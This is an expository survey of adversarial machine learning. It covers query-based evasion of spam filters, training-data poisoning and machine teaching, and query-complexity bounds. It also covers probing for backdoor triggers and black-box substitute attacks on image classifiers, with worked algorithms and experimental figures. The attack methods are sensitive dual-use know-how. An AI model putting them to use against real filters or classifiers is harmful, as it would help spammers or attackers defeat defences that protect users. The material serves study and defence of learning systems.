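# Probing classifiers and steering online learners: two adversarial games in machine learning

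## What does it mean to probe a classifier or to teach a learner?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against them. Two of its oldest problems concern classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. In one, an attacker sends inputs to a finished classifier and uses its answers to build an input that it wrongly accepts. In the other, the attacker changes the classifier itself by supplying some of the examples it learns from. Spam filtering has served as a test case for both. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004. They object to the common practice of dating it to 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool a deep neural network.

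### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, spam and legitimate mail. The filter uses features, which are measured properties of a message, such as whether a given word occurs in it. The decision function is the rule that turns those features into a label. Lowd and Meek (2005) point out in *Adversarial Learning* that many spam filters use a linear decision function. Such a filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and flags the message if the sum exceeds a threshold T. In symbols, it flags a message with features x if w·x > T, where w is the list of weights.

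In an invented filter, "watch" has weight 2, "buy" has 1.5, "meeting" has −2, and the threshold T is 3. A message with "watch" and "buy" scores 3.5 and goes to the spam folder. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1.5, so the message reaches the inbox. The decision boundary is where the label changes, which for this filter is where w·x equals T. With two features that can take any value, the boundary is a straight line, and with thousands of features it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in more dimensions.

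Nobody writes thousands of weights by hand. The operator collects messages with known labels and runs a learning algorithm on them, and this is training. A common algorithm chooses the w that minimises

Σ ℓ(w; x, y) + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training messages, ℓ is a loss that grows as the answer for message x departs from its true label y, and λ sets how heavily the algorithm penalises large weights (a guard against fitting accidents of the sample). Good performance on the training messages is a guide to performance on new mail only if both come from the same source. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption, and for them it is the crux of the security problem, because an attacker who chooses some of the messages, early or late, can easily break it.

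Learners also differ in when they train. A batch learner takes a whole training set at once and returns one model, and the order of the examples makes no difference. An online learner updates its model after each example or small batch as the data arrive. One such update is a single step of gradient descent,

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇ℓ(w(t); x(t), y(t))

which moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss on the newest example, with η fixing the size of the step. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so order matters, and whoever supplies the examples can choose each one in the light of what the earlier ones did. Plenty of systems fall somewhere between, since an operator may simply retrain a batch learner every so often on the mail that has piled up.

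### What the attacker can touch, know, want and pay

The basic division between attacks is by what the attacker can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks at the deployment stage, when the model is finished, from attacks at the training stage. At deployment, the attacker can change only its own inputs. Evasion means changing an input so that a fixed classifier no longer flags it. At the training stage, the attacker can add or alter examples, which is called poisoning. Older papers, following Barreno and colleagues, call deployment-stage attacks exploratory and training-stage attacks causative.

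Probing belongs to the deployment stage but is not the same thing as evasion. A query is an input that someone sends to a classifier in order to see its answer, and probing means choosing queries so as to learn about a classifier whose internals are hidden. A spammer who pads a message with words that are common in ordinary mail may evade a filter without having sent a single query. Conversely, a prober may never send spam at all. (Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, use "probing" for the whole deployment-stage class, so the word needs some care in the literature.)

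In Barreno and colleagues' example of poisoning, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words occur. If the operator trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, the filter becomes less likely to stop the sales pitch. The attack works only if the retraining happens before the campaign starts, and it works badly for messages full of words that are strong signs of spam.

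Machine teaching, the benign counterpart of poisoning, is the design of training data so that a known learning algorithm arrives at a chosen model, called the target model. The two use the same mathematics and differ only in the teacher's intentions. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) describe a geologist who picks rock samples to show to students and an attacker who sends designed emails to a filter that keeps adjusting its threshold.

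An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where it knows the model or the learning rule in full, to black-box access, where it can only observe answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. The most limited form of black-box access is label-only access, where the attacker sees the predicted label but no score or probability. A spammer who mails its own account and checks which folder the message lands in has roughly this access. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and they justify the strong white-box assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows something. If a malware detector classifies programs by their behavior when run, inserting code that never runs will change nothing, so an attacker needs at least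 a rough idea of which features count.

Against a learner, white-box access means knowing the learning algorithm, and small details of the algorithm can matter a good deal. Suppose a learner fits a line y = θx and the teacher wants θ = 1. For ordinary least squares, the single example x = 1, y = 1 is enough. Ridge regression adds the penalty λθ², and with λ = 1 it learns θ = 1/2 from the same example. A teacher who knows λ instead shows x = 1, y = 2, which is not on the target line y = x but makes the learner fit θ = 1.

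Attackers also have different goals. Spammers usually want false negatives, spam that reaches the inbox. Others want false positives, like the unscrupulous merchant Barreno and colleagues mention, who would like a security system to block traffic to a competitor's shop. With access to only 1% of the training messages, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this second kind of attack to make SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter, useless. Barreno and colleagues also cite a 1993 theoretical result by Kearns and Li that an attacker with arbitrary control over a share ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate on future examples at or below ε. For an error target of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. The theorem concerns a worst case over possible data, so the agreement with the SpamBayes figure is partly luck.

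The evasion cost measures how much worse the changed input serves the attacker than the one they wanted to send. Lowd and Meek's spammer, for example, has an ideal sales pitch. Each alteration reduces sales, and deleting the product's name reduces them more than deleting most other words. In poisoning, the perturbation cost is usually the distance between the poisoned data and the clean data. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggests counting the changed examples or adding up how far the attacker has moved their features. These costs partly represent the risk of discovery. Queries carry that risk too, because a flood of odd test messages would alert the operator.

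### One threshold, found in three ways

Zhu, Singla and colleagues use a very simple classifier to show how much easier it is to teach than to probe. Message scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct rule flags every message with a score of at least θ. All labels are correct. The task is to locate θ within an interval no wider than 0.001, so that any threshold chosen from that interval is off by at most 0.001.

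A passive learner receives messages at random, each with its label. It can conclude only that θ lies between the highest-scoring legitimate message and the lowest-scoring spam. With n random messages, the average gap between neighbouring scores is about 1/n, and so is the uncertainty about θ. A precision of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,000 messages. Nearly all of them are unnecessary, because only the two closest to θ, one on each side, determine the range.

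A prober picks its own scores and can use binary search. Let θ be 0.3. The prober sends a message with score 0.5, and the filter flags it, so θ is at most 0.5. It tries 0.25, which passes, and then 0.375, which the filter flags. After three queries θ must lie between 0.25 and 0.375, an interval of width 1/8. Every further query halves the interval, and after ten its width is 1/1024, slightly under 0.001. (Zhu, Singla and colleagues describe a learner that asks an oracle for labels; someone who queries a finished filter is doing the same thing.)

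A teacher already knows θ, so it needs only two examples: a message with score 0.2995 labeled "legitimate" and one with score 0.3005 labeled "spam". Any learner that makes no mistakes on its training data must put its threshold between these scores, and therefore within 0.001 of θ.

The differences between the three methods grow as the required precision rises. For a precision of one part in a million, random sampling needs on the order of a million examples, binary search needs 20, and the teacher still needs two.

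This is because the prober doesn't know the threshold and has to extract it from the filter, which returns at most one yes or no per query. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 positions and nine only 512, so no strategy can guarantee an interval as narrow as 0.001 with nine queries. The teacher already knows the threshold and only has to convey it, which it can do to any number of decimal places through the scores of the two messages. Zhu, Singla and colleagues compare teaching to a code in which the target model is the message, the training set is the code word, and the learning algorithm is the decoder. The teacher must therefore know the algorithm, as in the ridge regression case, while a prober in this example needs to know only that there is a threshold.

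The advantage also holds in more than one dimension, at least for some learners. A hard-margin support vector machine is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Two examples are enough to teach it any hyperplane in any number of dimensions. The teacher places them on opposite sides of the hyperplane, at equal distances from it, with the line between them perpendicular to it.

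Two examples may not be enough for a real poisoning attack. The teacher in the example writes the entire training set, and the model it teaches is the correct one. Suppose instead that a spammer wants the filter above to flag nothing below 0.6. The spammer can send examples at 0.5995 and 0.6005, but the operator also has honest examples of spam with scores of 0.4, and no threshold fits both. The attacker has to alter the honest data, outweigh it, or exploit a learner that tolerates some errors. It may not control the labels either. If people label the mail correctly by hand, the message at 0.5995 enters the training set as spam and doesn't teach the filter the threshold the spammer wants.

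The figure for probing shows only a single score, so finding the boundary also finds the spammer's best message, the one with the highest score that still passes. With thousands of words as features, these become separate tasks. Lowd and Meek's attacker looks only for an unflagged message with a low evasion cost and does not try to learn the whole boundary.

### In what sense these are games

In game theory, a game has players whose results depend on one another's choices. Here the players are the attacker and the defender who runs the classifier. Their aims differ but need not be exact opposites. For example, a spammer wants sales, so a mistake by the filter is useful to the spammer only if it leads to a sale.

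The order of moves is also part of the game. In both of the games Barreno and colleagues describe, the defender moves first by choosing a learning algorithm. In the deployment-stage game, the attacker then chooses how to produce the inputs that the trained classifier will face, possibly after probing it. In the training-stage game, the attacker also chooses how to influence the training data. The algorithm runs after these choices, and each side then assesses its losses. Dasgupta and Collins likewise treat the learner as the usual first mover, because it typically publishes its classifier without knowing that an adversary is present.

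In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move, and the other sees it and replies. Who moves first in poisoning depends on what counts as a move. The defender does if choosing the learning algorithm counts. If the algorithm is taken as given, the attacker moves first by setting the training data, and the learner replies by training on them. Zhu writes the poisoning of a batch learner in this second form, as an optimisation problem with the learner's training as a constraint.

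Much of the published work holds the algorithm fixed and optimises the other side's strategy. Lowd and Meek's filter does not change while the attacker queries it, and in the vast majority of the teaching problems that Zhu, Singla and colleagues reviewed, the learner does not anticipate being taught. In 2018, Zhu described research on adversarial learning as "largely non-game theoretic", with some exceptions. The simplification is a reasonable starting point because it replaces a vague contest with a question that has a definite answer, namely how well an attacker can do against a particular classifier or learning rule.

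Biggio and Roli recount how spammers in 2005 began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and researchers built classifiers that used visual features instead. An attack that is optimal against a fixed filter is one move in a sequence like this. Barreno and colleagues allow for a repeated version of their game, in which both sides remember earlier rounds and try to minimize their total loss. Zhu, Singla and colleagues list designing a learner that can plan for the attacker's next move as a problem for future research.

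## How few queries does it take to find an input that a classifier lets through?

Ten queries are enough to locate a threshold on a single score to within 0.001. A spam filter that uses thousands of words is harder to search, because a message can be changed in thousands of ways, and most combinations of changes either alter more than necessary or fail to get the message through. In 2005 Lowd and Meek formalized the spammer's search as a mathematical problem, which they named adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The name is slightly misleading, because the attacker is trying to find one good message rather than reconstruct the classifier.

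### The attacker's problem

Lowd and Meek give their attacker one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, which a spammer could easily supply. The attacker knows what the features are, can send any combination of feature values as a query, and sees only the label. It also has an evasion cost a(x) for every input x. The paper concentrates on linear costs,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|

where z is the message the spammer would ideally send, aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit, and the sum runs over all D features. If every price is 1, the cost is uniform. For a message described by the words in it, the uniform cost is simply the number of words the spammer has added or removed.

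The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest evasion cost of any input that the classifier accepts. An exact solution to the attacker's problem is an accepted input with that cost. When the attacker cannot find one, it can look for an accepted input whose cost is at most k times the MAC.

A class of classifiers is ACRE learnable if a single algorithm solves the problem against every classifier in the class, for every cost function under consideration, with a polynomial number of queries. A polynomial number grows like a fixed power of D and of the length of the description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. An exponential number, such as 2^D, doubles with every added feature. The class is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm always gets within a factor k of the MAC.

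Learnability depends on the cost function as well as the classifier. If all accepted messages served the spammer equally well, the spammer could send the accepted message it started with and would need no queries. An attacker who can work out the classifier's exact parameters can handle any reasonable cost function, because it can do the rest of the optimisation without more queries.

### Continuous features

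The first algorithm works against linear classifiers whose features can take any value. For example, a filter with two features might flag an input when 2x₁ + x₂ > 4. The attacker wants to send (3, 2), which scores 8. The attacker knows that the filter accepts (0, 0), but doesn't know the weights, 2 and 1, or the threshold, 4.

The attacker first looks for a feature that flips the label. Starting from the flagged input, it changes one feature at a time to its value in the accepted input. The label must change at some point, so this takes at most D queries. In the example, the first change turns (3, 2) into (0, 2), which scores 2 and passes. Lowd and Meek call a pair of inputs a sign witness if they differ in one feature and get different labels. Here, x₁ must have a positive weight, since the filter flags the input with the larger value. The attacker can treat this weight as 1, because multiplying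 all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels.

A binary search between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 3, with x₂ held at 2, then finds the boundary at x₁ = 1. From there the attacker lowers x₁ by one more unit, to about (0, 2), which is 1 below the threshold in the attacker's own units.

That lets the attacker measure the weight of every other feature relative to that of x₁. Starting from (0, 2), it raises x₂ in increasingly large steps until the filter flags the input, then narrows down the crossing point with another binary search. The label changes once x₂ has risen by 2. Two units of x₂ have the same effect as one unit of x₁, so the weight of x₂ is 1/2 if the weight of x₁ is 1, which matches the true ratio of 2 to 1. If even a very large step in either direction leaves the label unchanged, the attacker treats the feature's weight as zero.

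Finally, the attacker changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. With equal unit costs, this is x₁. Lowering it by 2 reduces the score from 8 to 4, so the input passes, at a cost of 2. If x₁ instead costs 3 per unit, its ratio falls to 1/3, below the 1/2 of x₂, and it is better to lower x₂ by 4. This costs 4, whereas lowering x₁ by 2 would cost 6.

A single feature is enough because the score and the cost are both plain sums. Changing the best feature lowers the score by the same amount per unit of cost, however far the feature has already moved, so changing several features never helps. The solution can be unrealistic for the same reason. In the second case x₂ ends up at −2, which is impossible if x₂ counts how often a word occurs.

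The attacker runs about D of these searches, and the number of queries in each grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the MAC for any ε above zero. In Lowd and Meek's terms, linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear costs.

### Words that are present or absent

Many spam filters record only whether a word occurs in an email. These features have no intermediate values, so the line searches no longer work, and the attacker may not even be able to find out which words matter.

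Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a sign witness exists for a given feature is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Suppose three features have weights 3, 5 and 9, and a fourth has weight 0.5. The extra half point can change a label only if some of the other weights add up to exactly the threshold. This is possible with a threshold of 12, since 3 + 9 = 12, but not with a threshold of 11. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is an NP-complete problem called subset sum. It is hard even when all the numbers are known, so an attacker who could read the weights would still face the same difficulty.

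The second algorithm does not need this knowledge. It starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal one, meaning the words to add and the words to leave out. To shorten the list, it tries undoing each change in turn and replacing any two changes with a single new one, and it keeps the result if the filter still accepts the message. Suppose the ideal message is a sales pitch that scores 1.8 above the threshold, and the list is down to adding "agenda" and "lunch", each with weight −1. The filter would reject the message without either word. But "meeting", with weight −2, lowers the score as much as both together, so the algorithm can replace them with one word. It stops when the filter rejects every further removal and swap.

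Under uniform costs, the final message never has more than twice the necessary number of changes. To see why, suppose that m changes would be enough, and that together they lower the score by the required amount u. The best of them must lower it by at least u/m. Now suppose the algorithm had stopped with more than 2m changes. None of these is superfluous, so after undoing any one of them, the others lower the score by less than u in total. There are at least 2m others, which makes at least m pairs, so some pair lowers the score by less than u/m. Swapping this pair for the best of the m changes would have kept the message below the threshold, and the algorithm would have found that swap before stopping. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two messages have in common.)

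Linear classifiers with such yes-or-no features are ACRE 2-learnable. The proof depends on uniform costs, so it does not cover a spammer who minds losing some words more than others.

### The Hotmail experiment

The second algorithm needs many queries because of the swaps. A list of 20 changes contains 190 pairs, and with 23,000 candidate words there are more than four million possible swaps. For their experiments, Lowd and Meek therefore had the algorithm record which changes had already failed and test only enough pairs to guarantee that at least one was average or worse.

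They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteer recipients had labelled by hand. The filters had almost 290,000 features and used two standard methods of setting the weights, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both had strict thresholds that flagged 10% of the legitimate test mail, though the researchers attributed part of that error to inconsistent labelling.

The simulated spammer knew only a fraction of the features. It worked from one of three word lists: a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 words chosen at random. Lowd and Meek measured the size of a change by the number of words added or obscured. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, each time starting from one spam message and one legitimate message.

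| Word list and filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the MAC | Median queries | Most queries in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
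| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, the median number of words changed was within 17% of the minimum. The worst runs changed 50% more words than the minimum, while the theorem allows 100% more. A short word list worked nearly as well as the dictionary. It cut the median number of queries by a factor of ten or more, but required changing 2 extra words against the maximum entropy filter and 8 to 11 against naive Bayes. The naive Bayes filter was harder to evade because it had fewer large weights, so the spammer had to change more words and consider more swaps.

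These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attack could not start because the spammer found no feature that flipped the label. The spammer could change only the words in the message body, and sometimes other features determined the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a spammer could usually get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. That is plausible, but they report no test of it.

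Even 9,000 test emails are a lot for disguising a single message. A skilled spammer would need fewer, since Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and say that domain knowledge can reduce the queries significantly. But they leave open whether knowledge of a frequently retrained filter would still be useful the next day.

### Searching without learning the boundary

The continuous algorithm estimates every weight but uses only the best one. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the attacker can skip most of this estimation, and that the same idea works against a much larger family of classifiers.

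A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A ball is convex and a ring is not. Nelson and colleagues call a classifier convex-inducing if either the inputs it flags or the inputs it accepts form a convex region. Both regions are convex for a linear filter. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of a typical input is also convex-inducing, because its accepted region is a ball. Mapping the whole boundary of a general convex region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D, but the attacker needs only one input that it knows the classifier accepts and that differs little from the one it wants to send.

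The easier case is a convex flagged region with linear costs. For any cost C, the attacker can reach 2D inputs by raising or lowering a single feature until the change costs C. If the filter flags all of them, it must also flag every input that costs C or less, because those inputs lie between the 2D points and the flagged region is convex. The MAC is then at least C. If the filter accepts any of them, the MAC is at most C, and the attacker already has an accepted input at that cost. The attacker can therefore run a binary search on the cost, using at most 2D queries per step.

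In the two-feature example with equal unit costs, suppose the attacker knows that the MAC is between 1 and 4. It tests points at cost 2, the geometric mean of those bounds. The filter flags (5, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 0), but (1, 2) scores 4 and passes, so the MAC is at most 2. The attacker can also drop the first three directions, because by convexity the filter flags everything on the way to those points. It continues searching in the remaining direction, where its lower bound on the MAC rises toward 2, and never learns the weight of x₂.

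The number of rounds depends on how far apart the bounds are at the start and how close the attacker wants to get. If C⁺ is the initial lower bound on the MAC and C⁻ the upper bound, getting within a factor of 1 + ε takes

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

rounds, where the outer brackets mean rounding up. The search therefore takes at most 2·D·L queries, which Nelson and colleagues write as O(L·D), the same order as for the method that estimates all the weights of a linear filter.

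A refinement reduces the number of queries to O(L + √L·D). The attacker first searches along one direction for about √L steps, then tests the other directions at the resulting lower bound. If the filter flags all of them, the attacker has greatly narrowed the range for the MAC using few queries. Otherwise, the attacker can permanently discard at least one direction. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than max{D, L} queries in the worst case, so there is limited room for improvement. With too few queries, all the flagged ones lie in a flat slice of the space, and the attacker cannot rule out that an input just beside it would get through at a much lower adversarial cost.

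For 1,000 features, initial bounds of 1 and 16, and a target of 1% above the MAC, L is 9. The simple search then takes at most 18,000 queries and the refined one about 14,000, while the lower bound is 1,000. For a target of 10%, L is 5, and the simple search has the better guarantee, at most 10,000 queries. Against a linear filter, the attacker can skip up to half the search directions, because the accepted input it starts with shows which way to move each feature.

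If the accepted region is convex, testing 2D points is no longer enough, because the region may touch the set of inputs the attacker is willing to use somewhere between those points. Nelson and colleagues adapt a method in which the attacker takes a random walk through the accepted region, estimates its centre, cuts away the side less useful to the attacker, and repeats. This takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial and therefore efficient by the formal definition, but for 1,000 features it comes to 10¹⁵ queries, far more than any mail server would answer.

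The easier case has practical obstacles too. The queries are points in feature space, and a spammer has to send actual emails that produce those feature values. Answers may be noisy, and the attacker may know only some of the features. The queries also all spread out from the message the spammer wants to send, which makes the spammer's intentions easy to guess. Nelson and colleagues concede most of this and present their algorithms as tools for analysts who want to find weaknesses in their own filters.

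Not all classifiers are convex-inducing. Lowd mentions on his *Research* page later work with Stevens (2013) on classifiers that combine several linear boundaries. That work showed that nonlinear classifiers can also be vulnerable to similar attacks.

### Why the measure of cost matters

A linear cost, also called an ℓ₁ cost, adds up the sizes of the changes to the features. It belongs to the family of ℓₚ costs, which raise the size of each change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. With p = 2 this gives the ordinary straight-line distance, and as p goes to infinity the cost approaches the size of the largest single change.

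The choice looks like a technicality, but it can decide whether an efficient attack exists. For convex flagged regions and p = 2, Nelson and colleagues prove that getting within any fixed factor 1 + ε of the MAC can take at least

α^((D − 2)/2) queries, with α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

Suppose the attacker will accept twice the minimum, so that ε = 1 and α = 4/3. The bound is then about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and about 10⁶² with 1,000. Exponential lower bounds also hold for other values of p above 1 when ε is small enough.

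The reason is that the inputs within a given ℓ₁ cost form a diamond with only 2D corners, and if the corners are inside the flagged region, so is the whole diamond. The inputs within a given straight-line distance form a round ball with no corners. A modest number of flagged points leaves most of the ball's surface uncovered, and the filter may let inputs through at any uncovered place. For p = 2, the 2D test points still get the attacker within a factor of about √D of the MAC, or about ten for 100 features.

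These statements are about the worst classifier in the family. Against a linear filter, which also belongs to the family, an attacker can estimate the weights as before and use them to calculate the nearest accepted point for any p. When the accepted region is convex, the random-walk method works for every p of 1 or more. p = 1 is the only case in which Nelson and colleagues have an efficient method for both kinds of region.

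### When probing is provably expensive

Lowd and Meek give an example of a classifier that defeats probing. It has D yes-or-no features and accepts exactly two inputs. The attacker knows one of them but would rather use the other. Every other input is flagged, so each flagged query rules out only that one input, and the attacker may have to try up to 2^D possibilities, which is more than a billion for 30 features. A short logical formula describes this classifier, but some classifiers with short formulas are much easier to probe. If a classifier flags an input exactly when certain features are present and certain others are absent, an attacker with one flagged example can identify all the conditions in D queries by flipping one feature at a time.

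According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Vorobeychik and Li later proved that anyone who can efficiently learn a classifier can also efficiently reverse engineer it. This does not contradict the example, because an accurate copy can still be useless for evasion. If a copy of the two-input classifier flags everything, it is wrong on only two of the 2^D inputs, but one of those two is the input the attacker is looking for.

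A filter that accepts only two messages is useless in practice. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) asks whether accurate classifiers can also require many queries to attack. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training data. Its aim is more ambitious than a spammer's. After its queries, it must commit to a rule for altering every input slightly so that the classifier gets many of them wrong. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can, for 99% of training sets, cause at least half the errors that a white-box attacker could.

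Their main lower bound comes from counting. After q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can have arrived at no more than 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule succeeds against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker then needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, a success rate of 99% takes at least 20 queries. The same kind of counting showed that nine queries cannot locate a threshold to within 0.001. A classifier is therefore harder to attack if outsiders cannot predict its boundary from the learning method alone. Głuch and Urbanke call this property high entropy.

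Głuch and Urbanke compare two learners on the same task, in which the data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary zigzags between the segments depending on where the examples fell. Queries at one end reveal almost nothing about the other end. They prove that an attacker who wants a sufficiently large share of the white-box errors needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. A linear classifier trained on the same data has a straight boundary, which the attacker can approximately recover by using two binary searches to find two points on it, however large the training set was. For a simplified model of one small type of neural network, they prove a lower bound on the number of queries proportional to D.

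Another of their theorems links security to accuracy. Under certain conditions, a learner whose error rate is 2^(−k) has a query complexity at least proportional to k. This is limited reassurance, because k grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. If a learner errs on one input in a million, with errors equally likely everywhere, and a white-box attacker could fool it on half of all inputs, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 18 queries. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who had a different goal, sent thousands of queries.

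Głuch and Urbanke also describe a general defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error rate. Its guarantee is just as modest, because it covers k queries only if the attacker changes inputs by no more than roughly 1/(k√D) of the distance between the classes, where D is the number of features. With 10,000 features and 100 queries, that is one ten-thousandth of the distance.

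Simple statistics of a classifier's answers are not enough to determine how many queries a prober needs. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, show this for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a tampered classifier return a label chosen by an attacker. The prober sees only labels and tries to find a trigger that works. Hwang and Seok construct two families of H candidate classifiers. Each trigger has the same success rate in both families, and each query returns the same mix of labels when averaged over the classifiers in a family. The best strategy still needs on the order of log H queries for one family and on the order of H for the other, or roughly ten queries and a thousand when there are 1,000 candidates. The families differ in which classifiers give which label, and this determines how many candidates each answer eliminates. Hwang and Seok then trained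 image classifiers to reproduce both families and confirmed the predicted numbers of queries.

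## How is a neural network probed, and can the probing be detected?

A neural network is a classifier built in layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The last layer returns a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. This structure lets a network tell cats from dogs, which no single weighted sum of pixels does well. It also gives the network a curved decision boundary, and the search methods of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues do not work on it.

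Evading an image classifier usually means changing a picture so slightly that a person still recognises it but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example, and the evasion cost is its distance from the original. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

### Why the earlier searches fail

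An invented classifier with two features shows the problem. It flags an input unless x₁·x₂ is at least 1, and the attacker would like to send (0, 0). If distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes to the two features, the nearest accepted inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at distance 2. Nelson and colleagues' search changes one feature at a time. At distance 3 it tries (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the classifier flags all four because each product is zero. If the flagged region were convex, the attacker could conclude that no input closer than 3 is accepted. Here that conclusion is false, because (1, 1) is accepted at distance 2. The accepted region is not convex either, since it contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not the point halfway between them.

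Measuring weights doesn't help the attacker, because a weight measured at one point can have the wrong sign at another. Raising x₁ brings the attacker closer to acceptance when x₂ is positive and further away when x₂ is negative.

Images also have many features. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528, and testing all of them in both directions takes about 300,000 queries per round. Image researchers also usually measure changes by straight-line distance (ℓ₂) or the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞), rather than by the linear cost for which Nelson and colleagues had their best guarantees. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, attributes such choices mostly to the habits of each research area rather than to an analysis of what attackers can do.

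A smooth curved surface looks almost flat from close up, so within a small neighbourhood the network behaves much like a linear classifier. An attacker can still exploit this by taking a short step, measuring again and taking another. The gradient, which lists how fast a score changes with each pixel value, gives the best direction for each step. This method doesn't guarantee a near-minimal cost, because a series of short steps can end at a point that is the best only in its neighbourhood.

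With white-box access, the attacker calculates the gradient from the network's weights. A black-box attacker has to obtain it from a copy of the network, from the scores, or from the labels.

### Attacking a copy

In the substitute attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, builds adversarial examples against it, and sends them to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on data its users uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the service trained a classifier with an accuracy of 94.97% and let them see only the labels it assigned.

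For one version of the attack, the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked MetaMind's classifier to label them, and trained a substitute on the answers. They then made a new image from each old one:

x_new = x + λ · sgn(∂F/∂x)

F is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave to x, and sgn replaces each slope with +1 or −1. The step size λ was 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The target labelled the new images, and the researchers retrained the substitute on the larger set. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400. The formula directs queries to places where the output is changing. When the researchers queried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

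They attacked the finished substitute with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the substitute's error. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the resulting images. With a second substitute, which started from 150 images in a standard test set, it mislabelled 84.24%. People could still read the digits, but a shift of almost a third of the range from black to white is noticeable.

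The copies were poor classifiers, and the one that started from trackpad drawings labelled only 67% of test digits correctly. In a similar experiment with traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes produced examples that fooled the target at least as often as the others' examples did. The attack requires only that the two networks have similar gradients around the images in question, and Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients were correlated.

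Transferability is the tendency of adversarial examples to fool models other than the one they were built on. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression, a linear method, can both serve as substitutes for every type of model in the study except decision trees. Papernot and colleagues also attacked models they had trained on Amazon's and Google's platforms. After 800 queries, they used logistic regression substitutes to make examples that the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94% of the time.

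The number of queries doubles with every round, but an attacker can limit the growth by creating new images from only a random selection of the existing ones. Starting from 100 images, three full rounds followed by three rounds of 400 new images take 2,000 queries, compared with 6,400 for six full rounds. Papernot and colleagues report that such sampling does not make the substitute much less accurate.

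They also say that the substitute's architecture (the number and type of its layers) has a limited effect on the attack, but their own figures suggest a larger one. Across nine architectures, the share of examples that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%, and the best substitute had the same architecture as the target.

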